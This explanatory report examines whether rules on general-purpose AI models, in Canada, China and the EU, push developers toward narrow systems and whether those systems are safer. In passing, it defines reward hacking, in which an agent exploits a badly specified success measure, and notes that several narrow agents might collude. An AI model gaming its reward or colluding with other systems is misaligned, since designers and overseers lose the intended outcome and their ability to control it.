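# Do rules on general-purpose AI models push developers toward narrow systems, and are narrow systems safer?

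## The claim and the terms it needs

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Narrow AI systems do one task or a few closely related ones. In recent years, some governments have written laws with rules for general-purpose models that don't apply to narrow systems. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. These laws are mainly meant to control the models they cover, but some people also hope that developers will turn to narrow systems to avoid the burden, and that this will make AI safer.

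Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, expressed that hope to Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2024) on 5 February. The committee was studying Bill C-27, which contained a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and the minister's draft amendments had added a category for general-purpose systems. The MP Rick Perkins asked whether that category went too far, since he thought it might cover a company in his riding that was trying to train AI to tell a scallop from a surf clam. Bengio said it did not. He said that general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous if misused, and that their possible harms were the most uncertain. More oversight would also be "an encouragement for developers to create more specialized systems", which he said most applications in business, science and medicine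 need. He added that a large language model can become a system that can answer only some specific questions, and is then "much more innocuous".

That short reply contains two claims. The *steering claim* is that rules on general-purpose models change what developers build. The *safety claim* is that what they build instead is safer. Either can be true while the other is false. A law might push many firms into narrow products that do as much damage as the general ones would have, or narrow systems might be far safer but the law might not lead anyone to build them.

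Todd Bailey, a lawyer at the Canadian industry body Scale AI, cast doubt on both parts of the claim in hearings on the same bill. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, he said large models had become so big and expensive that innovation would turn toward small language models, which do better at targeted tasks. If he was right, developers would make that shift without a law. He also thought the bill's focus on general-purpose technology was a little misguided, because smaller models can cause some of the same harms and perhaps worse ones.

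In later testimony, Bengio gave more weight to the forces working against specialisation. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2026) in March that the world could have safe and beneficial AI without building dangerous machines, but that competition between the leading companies, and between China and the United States, was pushing the other way. But eleven days earlier he had told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology (2026) that legal constraints would put "huge pressure on companies and markets". He was referring to a ban on deploying any system whose maker could not give strong scientific assurances of its safety, a much stricter measure than the "more oversight" of 2024.

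Canada never tested either claim, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Bill C-27 died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025). A newer bill, C-34, reached the House of Commons on 10 June 2026. *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) reports that it would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly.

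### Three ways to be narrow

A *general-purpose model* can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and firms can build it into many products. The EU's legal definition is similar. A *narrow system* does one task or a small family of tasks, or its seller restricts it to those. A model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, while a system is the finished product around one or more models, including its interface, filters and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

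The line between general and narrow models is hard to draw. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", and the model looks broad under one description and narrow under another. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's predictor of the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, is also hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this type to related jobs, such as finding where a small molecule will bind. But it learned from data about molecules and cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting an email, so it would count as narrow if judged by its training data.

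A system can be narrow in three ways. It is *narrow by training* if its developer built it from the start on data for one domain or task, such as a shellfish sorter trained only on photographs of scallops and clams. It is *narrow by adaptation* if a developer took a general-purpose model and further trained it, filtered it or cut it down for one domain. A medical supplier might do this with X-ray images. It is *narrow by product* if the general-purpose model stays intact but the seller offers it for only one use, through the interface, the terms of service or a regulator's approval. A common example is a shop's customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's general-purpose model.

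Scholars often use "specialised" to describe different kinds of AI system. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a general-purpose model fine-tuned for a single prediction task is still general-purpose, because it relies on the broad internal representation it acquired earlier. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialised if users can ask it to perform only a few tasks, even if the model behind the interface has trillions of parameters. The shop's chatbot is therefore general-purpose by the first test and specialised by the second. For safety, the model matters at least as much as the interface, because an interface restricts users only if they cannot get around it.

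Bengio's 2024 answer covered two of the three kinds of narrow system. The systems he described as the only ones anyone knew how to build until recently are narrow by training. The language model that no longer "knows everything about the world" is narrow by adaptation. He assumed that adaptation actually removes the model's other knowledge, but that is an empirical question. He did not mention products that are narrow only at the surface.

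*Fine-tuning*, the usual way to adapt an existing model, is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The standard measure of how much computation training takes is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than the original training, and took less than a tenth as much in the cases that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) compares. The paper also reports general agreement that fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's general capabilities and seldom raises them much. This does not mean that fine-tuning removes those capabilities.

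The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, on the outputs of another. But this fine-tuning is possible only because somebody has already paid to develop a general-purpose model. A shift toward narrow systems made by adapting general-purpose models therefore need not reduce the number of general-purpose models.

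### Safer in what respect

The safety claim also needs to be split by type of risk, because narrow systems might be safer in one respect and no better in another. *Misuse risk* is the risk that a person uses an AI system to cause serious harm, for example to write malicious software or plan a chemical attack. *Agentic risk* is the risk that a system acting over many steps pursues its task in harmful ways nobody intended. Agency here means the ability to act autonomously, make and carry out plans, use tools and pursue goals, as described in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). One familiar failure is reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a badly specified measure of success to collect the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

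An AI system can be narrow and still be an agent, as a self-driving car is, or broad with little agency, like a chatbot that answers one question at a time on any subject. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper Bengio co-wrote mainly to propose a non-agentic kind of AI, treats narrowing agents as a partial remedy. A developer can limit an agent's intelligence by training it on a small dataset for one task, or by distilling it from a general model, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. The developer can also restrict the agent's actions, so that a driving system can only drive. The paper's conclusion is more guarded than "much more innocuous": such agents might be safe to operate if their capabilities are weak enough, but some agentic risk would remain, including the possibility that several narrow systems collude.

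### When a developer switches

The steering claim rests on a simple comparison of profits. Write P_G for the yearly profit that a developer would make from a general-purpose product if there were no rule, and P_N for the profit from a narrow one. Write C_G and C_N for the compliance cost on each route: the money, staff time and delay that the rule adds beyond what the developer would have spent anyway. A developer who would otherwise have gone general switches to narrow only if

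C_G − C_N > P_G − P_N

In words, the extra cost of the general route has to exceed the extra profit it brings. Suppose a rule costs $5 million a year on the general route and $1 million on the narrow one, an extra cost of $4 million. The table applies this rule to three imaginary developers, using invented figures in millions of dollars a year.

| Developer | Profit if general | Profit if narrow | Extra profit from going general | Effect of the rule |
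|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large laboratory | 100 | 40 | 60 | None: stays general |
| B, a mid-sized firm | 12 | 10 | 2 | Switches to narrow |
| C, a specialist | 8 | 15 | −7 | None: was already narrow |

Only B switches to a narrow system, because it was already close to indifferent between general and narrow. The rule changes the choice of only those developers whose extra profit from going general is between zero and $4 million. It would have to cost more than fifteen times as much to change A's choice. C is the kind of firm Bailey described. It builds small, targeted models because they are profitable, so its choice shouldn't be counted as a success for the law.

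How much a rule steers developers depends on the cost it adds, which is awkward for Bengio's argument. In March 2026 he rejected the idea that regulation had held Europe back. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the European code of practice asks companies to do what they were already doing, but makes their reports compulsory and gives the regulator power to intervene. This is a good defence against the charge that regulation strangles innovation, but it is also a reason to expect very little steering, because a rule that adds almost no cost leaves almost no one in B's position.

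The extra cost can be negative. If narrow products in sensitive fields carry heavy duties of their own, C_N may be larger than C_G, and the law then favours the general route. El-Mhamdi and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for this, arguing that it restricts some specialised models more than models with claims to general capability. They compare it to a medical code that gave a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on an eye.

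How B makes its narrow product also matters. B could train a model from scratch on specialist data, but it may be cheaper to rent A's general-purpose model and sell it for a single use. There would then be one fewer developer of general-purpose models, and A would have one more customer. If a rule applies only above a certain amount of training compute, B could also avoid it by building a smaller general-purpose model instead of a narrow one.

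### What would count as evidence

If the steering claim is true, then after a rule takes effect, the share of narrow systems should rise more where the rule applies than where it does not. A rise alone is not enough evidence, because subsidies, chip shortages and falling prices for small models can also cause one. In another invented example, if narrow systems go from 30% to 40% of new releases in a country with the rule, and from 30% to 38% in a similar country without it, the rule would account for about two of the ten percentage points. Researchers can also compare a strict tier of the law with a lighter one in the same country.

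Real cases will be messier than that. Developers sell the same model across borders, so a rule in one place can change what people get in another, and firms may adjust before a law takes effect. Relabelling is a worse problem. If a company starts selling its general-purpose model as an assistant for accountants, the count of narrow systems rises even though no model has changed. A useful count therefore has to record which kind of narrowness each system has.

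Counts of models are still better evidence than investment totals, because one financing round can hide a regulation's effect on hundreds of smaller developers. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment. IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but a single investor country accounted for most of that, and the share was 28% in the figures for EU member states alone.

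There is little direct evidence of how developers have responded to the rules. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and notes that little is known about how its community is responding to the EU's AI Act. The study searches model documentation, user discussions and records of changes for explicit references to the act. Such references can show that developers have noticed the law, but they are weak evidence that anyone built something different because of it.

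Checking the safety claim requires testing the systems themselves. The natural way to measure misuse risk is an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without an AI system. The usual baseline is an internet search, but the claim is that narrow systems are safer than general-purpose ones, so testers also have to compare the narrow system with the general-purpose model it replaced. For agentic risk, testers can give narrow agents long tasks and watch for harmful shortcuts. If a model is narrow by adaptation, fine-tuning is cheap enough that a customer may be able to restore capabilities the developer removed. Testers should therefore try to restore them too, then repeat the uplift study on the modified model.

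## China's filing system and the models it lists

China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, and its internet regulator keeps a public list of the services that have passed its review. The list now has more than a thousand entries, from DeepSeek's models to a university's model for civil engineers. The rules hardly distinguish general-purpose models from narrow systems. A developer's obligations depend mainly on whether the public can use the service and on who runs the model. The list is therefore a weak test of whether rules on general-purpose models steer developers toward narrow systems.

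### Who has to file

Seven government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. In AGORA's translation (2023), the measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. This includes companies that offer a model through an API, an interface that lets other software call it. The measures define the technology only by its ability to generate content, so a model that writes only legal summaries meets the definition just as a general-purpose model does.

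Article 2 of the measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank can therefore give its staff even the most general chatbot without filing, while a garden centre that puts its own plant-care chatbot on a public website falls under the measures. It is unclear whether they cover services sold only to other businesses. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, by the consultancy AppInChina, recommends judging such services case by case.

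The heaviest duty comes from Article 17, which requires a security assessment and a filing from providers whose services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning they could sway what people think or move them to act together. Regulators read this phrase broadly. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and concluded that the new review generally applies to all public-facing generative AI products, and perhaps to some meant for business customers.

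The system has two procedures. A *filing* is a review by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) of a service that runs on the provider's own model. A *registration* is a lighter procedure at the local cyberspace office. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reserves registration for applications that directly call an already filed model. (English-language sources often call both procedures "registration".) According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), in practice a company needs a full filing if it built the model, hosts an open-source model itself, or changed a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If it only writes instructions for a filed model, registration may be enough.

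The table applies those rules to two services, one as broad as possible and one narrow.

| Service | Runs its own, fine-tuned or self-hosted model | Calls a model already filed | Open to staff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on any subject | Filing | Registration | Usually neither |
| Hospital assistant for one kind of enquiry | Filing | Registration | Usually neither |

Qian's *China's AI Landscape* counts five AI assistants run by public hospitals in China. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its patients faces the same filing procedure as a company launching a rival to ChatGPT. A general chatbot built on someone else's filed model faces a lighter procedure than either.

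In the previous section's inequality, C_G − C_N is close to zero, so the measures give a developer little reason to build a narrow system. They do give developers a reason to choose one kind of narrowness over another. If a company that wants a product to answer tax questions fine-tunes a model on tax law, it needs a filing. If it instead takes a filed general-purpose model and instructs it to discuss only tax, it may need only a registration. The second version is narrow only by product, since the underlying model is still general-purpose. Sabio recommends a similar arrangement to foreign companies, for whom calling a filed Chinese model is often the most practical way into the market.

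### What the review tests

The current national standard is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values, including incitement to overthrow the state and the promotion of violence or terrorism. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of other people. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

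To assess a model, the provider builds three banks of test questions and draws samples from them.

| What the questions test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of them |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

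When 300 questions of each kind are sampled, a model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden ones and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted questions cover China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, health and other subjects, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question. The provider also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which it should update weekly. It must discard any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy".

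One clause lets the developer of a model for a specific field leave out permitted questions on subjects the model does not deal with, but the developer must then add questions on those subjects to the bank the model must refuse. A tax model that does not deal with history, for example, must decline to discuss it. The clause saves the developer little work, but it means the assessment checks, on a limited set of sensitive subjects, that a specialised model stays within its field.

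Other clauses add requirements for some narrow services. Providers of medical information, psychological counselling or financial information need safeguards that match the risk, and the two extra categories apply to them. A counselling bot may therefore face more requirements than a chatbot that talks about films and recipes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that some specialised models face heavier duties than general ones in the EU, and the same complaint could apply to China.

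The standard's idea of safety also differs considerably from the one in Bengio's argument. None of the 31 categories explicitly covers help with building weapons, help with cyberattacks, or agents that go beyond their instructions, although headings such as national security and terrorism could include some of this. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content control comes first. Filing shows that a model handles sensitive subjects as the regulator wishes, which is weak evidence about misuse risk and almost none about agentic risk.

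Besides submitting its own test results, the provider gives the authorities test accounts, and officials or outside testers question the model before launch. If they are not satisfied, the provider fine-tunes the model and tries again. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a provider cannot really fail, though it may repeat this process for a long time. Bit Wise's interviews predate the present standard, but Sabio's account from August 2026 describes similar rounds of testing and repair.

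Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for deploying an existing one. Beijing officials claim to have cut their average to two months by assigning guidance to each applicant, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A new model in this market can be out of date within half a year, so even a two-month wait is a real compliance burden.

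But a company seems to go through most of that process only once per family of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, released as separate models, share a single entry, and Qian found that later versions generally do not appear in the records. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 mentions one changed filing and 133 new ones. The standard does require providers to reassess a model internally after a major update, which takes work but does not put them back in the queue.

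China's filing procedure, if anything, discourages developers from fine-tuning general-purpose models into narrow ones. A firm that serves ten professions with one general-purpose model and ten sets of instructions needs one filing and perhaps some registrations. If it fine-tuned a separate model for each profession, it would need ten filings.

### The counts

The CAC publishes totals about every two months. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* records 302 filings and 105 registrations at the end of 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 and 435 a year later. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 988 and 598 for 30 June 2026, and its *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 1,112 and 731 for 31 August. The October figures come from the CAC. The February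 and April totals below are sums of the December total and the new entries in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* and its entry for March and April.

| Date | Filings | Registrations | Registrations per 100 filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 | 35 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | 58 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | 60 |
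| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 61 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 61 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 66 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 77 |

The ratio of registrations to filings has more than doubled in under two years, but not steadily. It barely moved in the first half of 2026, when local offices added 68 registrations for every 100 filings the CAC added. Then in September and October, local offices added 224 registrations and the CAC added 133 filings, or 168 registrations for every 100 filings.

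The ratio compares companies that run a model with companies that use someone else's, so it does not measure whether developers are moving from general models to narrow applications. Either kind of company can sell a broad or a narrow product. For example, a registered app may be a general-purpose chatbot, and a filed model may only answer questions about law.

A new registration also doesn't have to mean a new product. In 2026 the CAC ran a nationwide campaign against irregular AI applications, and Sabio lists missing filings and registrations among the campaign's targets. The first phase alone dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to the July issue of the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026). Some of the autumn's registrations are probably for old apps whose owners feared enforcement. Local offices also announce approvals in batches. Beijing's total stood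 at 352 on 19 November, according to Jiemian's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), and 106 of those were new, which is enough to move a national two-month figure.

### How many of the listed models are narrow

The CAC's totals do not separate general models from narrow ones, so researchers have to rely on one city's figures and two studies of the filing records to learn the mix. The CAC's latest notice specifically mentions services that run on a phone and one that imitates a human companion, which suggests that the regulator is watching these kinds of services.

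Beijing's figures are the most direct. In January 2026, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) divided the city's 201 filed models into 121 general-purpose models (60%) and 80 models (40%) for particular industries, including government services, education, manufacturing and e-commerce. The city also reported that developers had made 92 of the models independently and fine-tuned the other 109 from models already on the list.

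The second split shows how little we can learn about a model from the label "industry-specific". Even if all 80 industry models were fine-tuned versions of broader models, at least 29 of the fine-tuned models would still be general-purpose. The published totals would also allow all 80 to have been developed independently. The city does not show how the two splits overlap, so outsiders can't tell how many of its narrow models were trained to be narrow and how many were adapted from broader ones. It also sorted the models by intended use rather than by testing what they could do, and published the result in an announcement celebrating Beijing's lead over other cities.

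Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* covered far more records, 3,739 as of April 2025, and classed 54% of them as cross-sector. Only 505 of the records came from the list of generative AI services that had gone through the full review. The other 3,234 came from an older filing procedure for algorithms, which still runs alongside the new one and which Bit Wise's lawyers regarded as largely a formality. A single company can appear many times, and Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 records, while DeepSeek had three.

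Trivium used DeepSeek's model to assign each record to one sector, then checked 500 of the assignments. It found them fairly accurate but warned that the categories were subjective. The larger problem is that the "cross-sector" category combines 939 records labelled general-purpose AI with 1,114 for multimedia, which include face-swapping apps, voice changers and noise reduction. A voice changer is a narrow system as defined here because it does one thing, even though many industries can use it. Without the multimedia group, the general-purpose share falls to 25%, which still includes translation tools.

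Qian examined more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and reached a different conclusion, finding that most leading developers were building for particular commercial uses. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which concentrate on large general-purpose text models, were in the minority. Alibaba's filings leaned toward shopping and Tencent's toward entertainment, while smaller start-ups tended to focus on either general models or a single field such as healthcare or finance. Models from universities and state bodies were narrower still, with some for civil engineering and others for law in China and Southeast Asia.

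Trivium and Qian drew on overlapping records, but Trivium found an industry still competing over core technology, while Qian found one that specialises. The seven months between the two studies may explain some of the difference, particularly as DeepSeek's breakthrough came early in 2025, but their definitions probably explain more. Trivium counts a video generator as core technology because so many industries can build on it, whereas Qian treats it as evidence that companies are branching out from text models. Neither study tested what any model could do.

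Because the list usually leaves out updates to existing models, counting its entries overstates specialisation and understates work on general models. A laboratory that releases five successive versions of a general-purpose model, each much stronger than the last, usually adds one entry, while five small firms that each launch a narrow service add five. Qian says real model development is far more active than the list suggests. The list also omits military work, companies' internal systems and services sold only abroad. Its dates run about three months late, and Qian's datasets, by the author's own account, are not perfectly clean.

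Alibaba's shopping tools are the hardest entries to use in testing the claim that rules steer developers toward narrow systems, because the company also makes Qwen, one of China's leading general-purpose models. Its narrow products are a way of selling Qwen rather than a replacement for it.

### What else could have moved the numbers

Qian found that dozens of cities pay companies a one-off reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (roughly $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The top reward would have more than covered the roughly $535,000 that the start-up MiniMax reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model.

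Rewards like these can exceed the cost of complying with the filing rules. They do not favour narrow systems as such, since a general-purpose model can earn the same sum, but they do favour filing over registration, and many modest models over one ambitious one. A company that would otherwise have called DeepSeek through an API might fine-tune a copy, file it and collect the money. Some of Beijing's 109 fine-tuned models may have begun this way, although the city's figures contain no evidence of it. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens (fragments of text), which rewards breadth. Five provinces account for over 80% of the development and deployment in Qian's data, but they are also rich and have many engineers, so the rewards cannot fully explain this concentration.

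National policy also promotes AI applications. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" opinions. CAICT, a state research institute, describes them in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) as a systematic effort to spread AI through the whole of society. According to the brokers Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), the policy aims for adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Such targets should increase the number of registered applications regardless of the filing rules.

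AI Plus is not a policy for narrow AI, though. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that the city issued its own measures to promote agents in July 2026. An agent may well be a general-purpose model with access to tools. The authorities are also helping the makers of large models. In June 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange published guidelines for these companies to use a special listing route, according to the June issue of Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

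American export controls make advanced chips harder to get, which could push developers toward narrow systems. A firm short of chips might fine-tune a small model instead of training a large one. The public list can't be used to check this because, by Trivium's description, it gives a service's name, owner, province and purpose, but not its training compute. Sabio says applicants do have to describe their computing resources to the regulator. Companies may also respond by looking for other chips. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has reportedly begun designing its own chip for running models, partly because of the controls.

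Demand also raises the number of registrations. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by the October count, according to ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that entrepreneurs set up 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. With that many new companies, most of them unable to train a leading model, registrations would rise under almost any rules.

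Revenue figures suggest that the industry is growing in both models and applications, not simply moving from one to the other. CAICT's estimates for 2025, reported in 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), show the model layer growing by 189% and the application layer by 22%. The model layer grew from a small base and still made up only 7% of an industry worth about 1.2 trillion yuan, while applications made up 55%. These shares and growth rates imply that applications added roughly 119 billion yuan in the year and models about 55 billion. An observer could cite the growth rates as proof of a rush into models, or the sums as proof of a rush into applications, but neither measures how general the products were.

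### What the list can show about cause

The best causal evidence in the records comes from DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Qian observed a surge in deployments about three months later and a surge in newly developed models about six months later, which roughly matches the time firms need to build something and get it through review. The Interim Measures did not change over this period, but a strong general-purpose model had become available for anyone to use. If many of the new deployments were narrow services, a general-purpose model made them possible, and the rule only caused them to be recorded.

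The measures are much harder to study. The list of generative AI services was created because of the rule, so it has no earlier data for comparison. The rule applies across the mainland, so no province can serve as a control group. The CAC also publishes only successful filings, so the list would leave out developers that gave up, turned to business customers or launched abroad while they waited. Those developers would be the clearest examples of a rule changing behaviour, and according to Bit Wise, some companies might well turn to business customers or launch abroad.

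Months of review before launch have not stopped Chinese companies from building general-purpose models. Beijing alone had 121 on file in January 2026. The list does not show how many more there would have been without the review, or whether the review led companies to build any of the 80 industry models also on file there. Both kinds of model go through the same procedure, so the reasonable starting assumption is that the review did very little to encourage industry models.

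Local rewards would make a better experiment. Researchers could compare filings in Xuhui, which raised its payment, with filings in nearby districts whose payments stayed the same, provided they matched each filing to a district and sorted the models by what they could do. The review may also change. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering requiring the full procedure only for higher-risk models. If the CAC made generality one of the criteria, researchers could compare filings before and after the change, which they can't do under the present rules.

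## The EU's line between general and narrow models, and the cost on each side

Unlike China's measures, the EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from narrow ones. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has duties that don't apply to a company selling a speech-transcription model, even if both models took the same computing power to train. If rules on general-purpose models steer developers toward narrow systems, the effect is most likely to appear in the EU. But the Act also imposes duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and medical diagnosis, and these apply to many narrow tools.

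### Where the line runs

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A developer can't easily check its own model against a definition like that, so in July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a simpler test. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

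- its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (1 followed by 23 zeros); and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, which is small by the standards of the leading laboratories. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission first proposed a threshold ten times lower. It raised the figure because the smaller models it had used as reference points came from academics and research non-profits. Even so, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research institute Epoch AI, which counted at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that may be.

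The Commission based the second condition on the view that a model able to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It also included image and video generators because they can produce varied pictures, though it accepts that they usually do less than language models.

A model that meets both conditions is presumed to be general-purpose, but it isn't if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. One that doesn't meet them may still count in exceptional cases if it is very versatile. The Commission gives several examples of models outside the rules. One is a language model that took only 10^22 FLOP to train and can't do a wide range of tasks. The others all took 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and the table shows six of them.

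| What the model does | Meets both conditions? | Why it is outside the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes | Does only a narrow task |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | Does only a narrow task |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes | Does only a narrow task |
| Makes music from lyrics and other prompts | Yes | Does only a narrow task |
| Plays chess or video games | No | Cannot generate language, or images or video from text |
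| Predicts the weather | No | Cannot generate language, or images or video from text |

The maker of the transcription model may have to show that the model is narrow, but the maker of the weather model doesn't have to, because the weather model doesn't meet the initial test. A model that outputs protein structures normally wouldn't meet it either, however dangerous its subject.

Models that are narrow by training are therefore exempt. A company that makes a general-purpose model can't get the same exemption just by selling it as a narrow product. The Act's definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and a company that builds its own general-purpose model into its own app has placed the model on the market. A laboratory that offered its general-purpose model only as a tax adviser would still have every duty that comes with such a model.

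How the EU treats a general model fine-tuned for a narrow use depends on who fine-tunes it. If the original developer does, the Commission considers the specialised version a later stage of the same model rather than a new model. The rules are much more lenient toward other companies that fine-tune the model.

### Two tiers of duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that a provider must:

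- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data; and
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

A provider needs only the copyright policy and the summary if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence, makes the weights and certain other information public, and does not charge for the model.

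These duties are mostly paperwork, and none requires a provider to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Only providers of models in the *systemic-risk tier* must look for dangers like that. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the basic threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

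Providers in the systemic-risk tier must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect each model and its hardware against theft and attack. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they may know this before training begins.

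Most large providers have signed a code of practice, which gives them a simple way to show that they comply. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code gives providers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can't argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission counts safeguards as part of the provider's duties. A developer therefore can't get a large general-purpose model out of this tier just by adding filters that confine it to one subject.

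Training a smaller general-purpose model is an easier way to avoid the EU's systemic-risk rules than building a narrow one. Providers estimate their own training compute, and the Commission allows an error of 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have taken slightly more than the 10^25 threshold for those rules. When a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, the compute used to train the large model does not count toward the smaller one's total, although the compute used to generate private training data does.

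The threshold dates from 2023 and now looks low. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. If the threshold doesn't change, the strictest general-purpose duties will apply to developers who are well behind the leaders and have less money to spend on compliance.

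### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Many narrow products start from someone else's general-purpose model. In China, a company that changes such a model's weights usually needs a full filing. In the EU, the company takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

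Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a company that adapts a model would become a provider only if it trained the model on more than about a third as much data as the original developer did. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, a legal-software firm would have to use more than 5 trillion. That is 100,000 times as much as a firm would use if it trained the model on 50 million tokens of case law.

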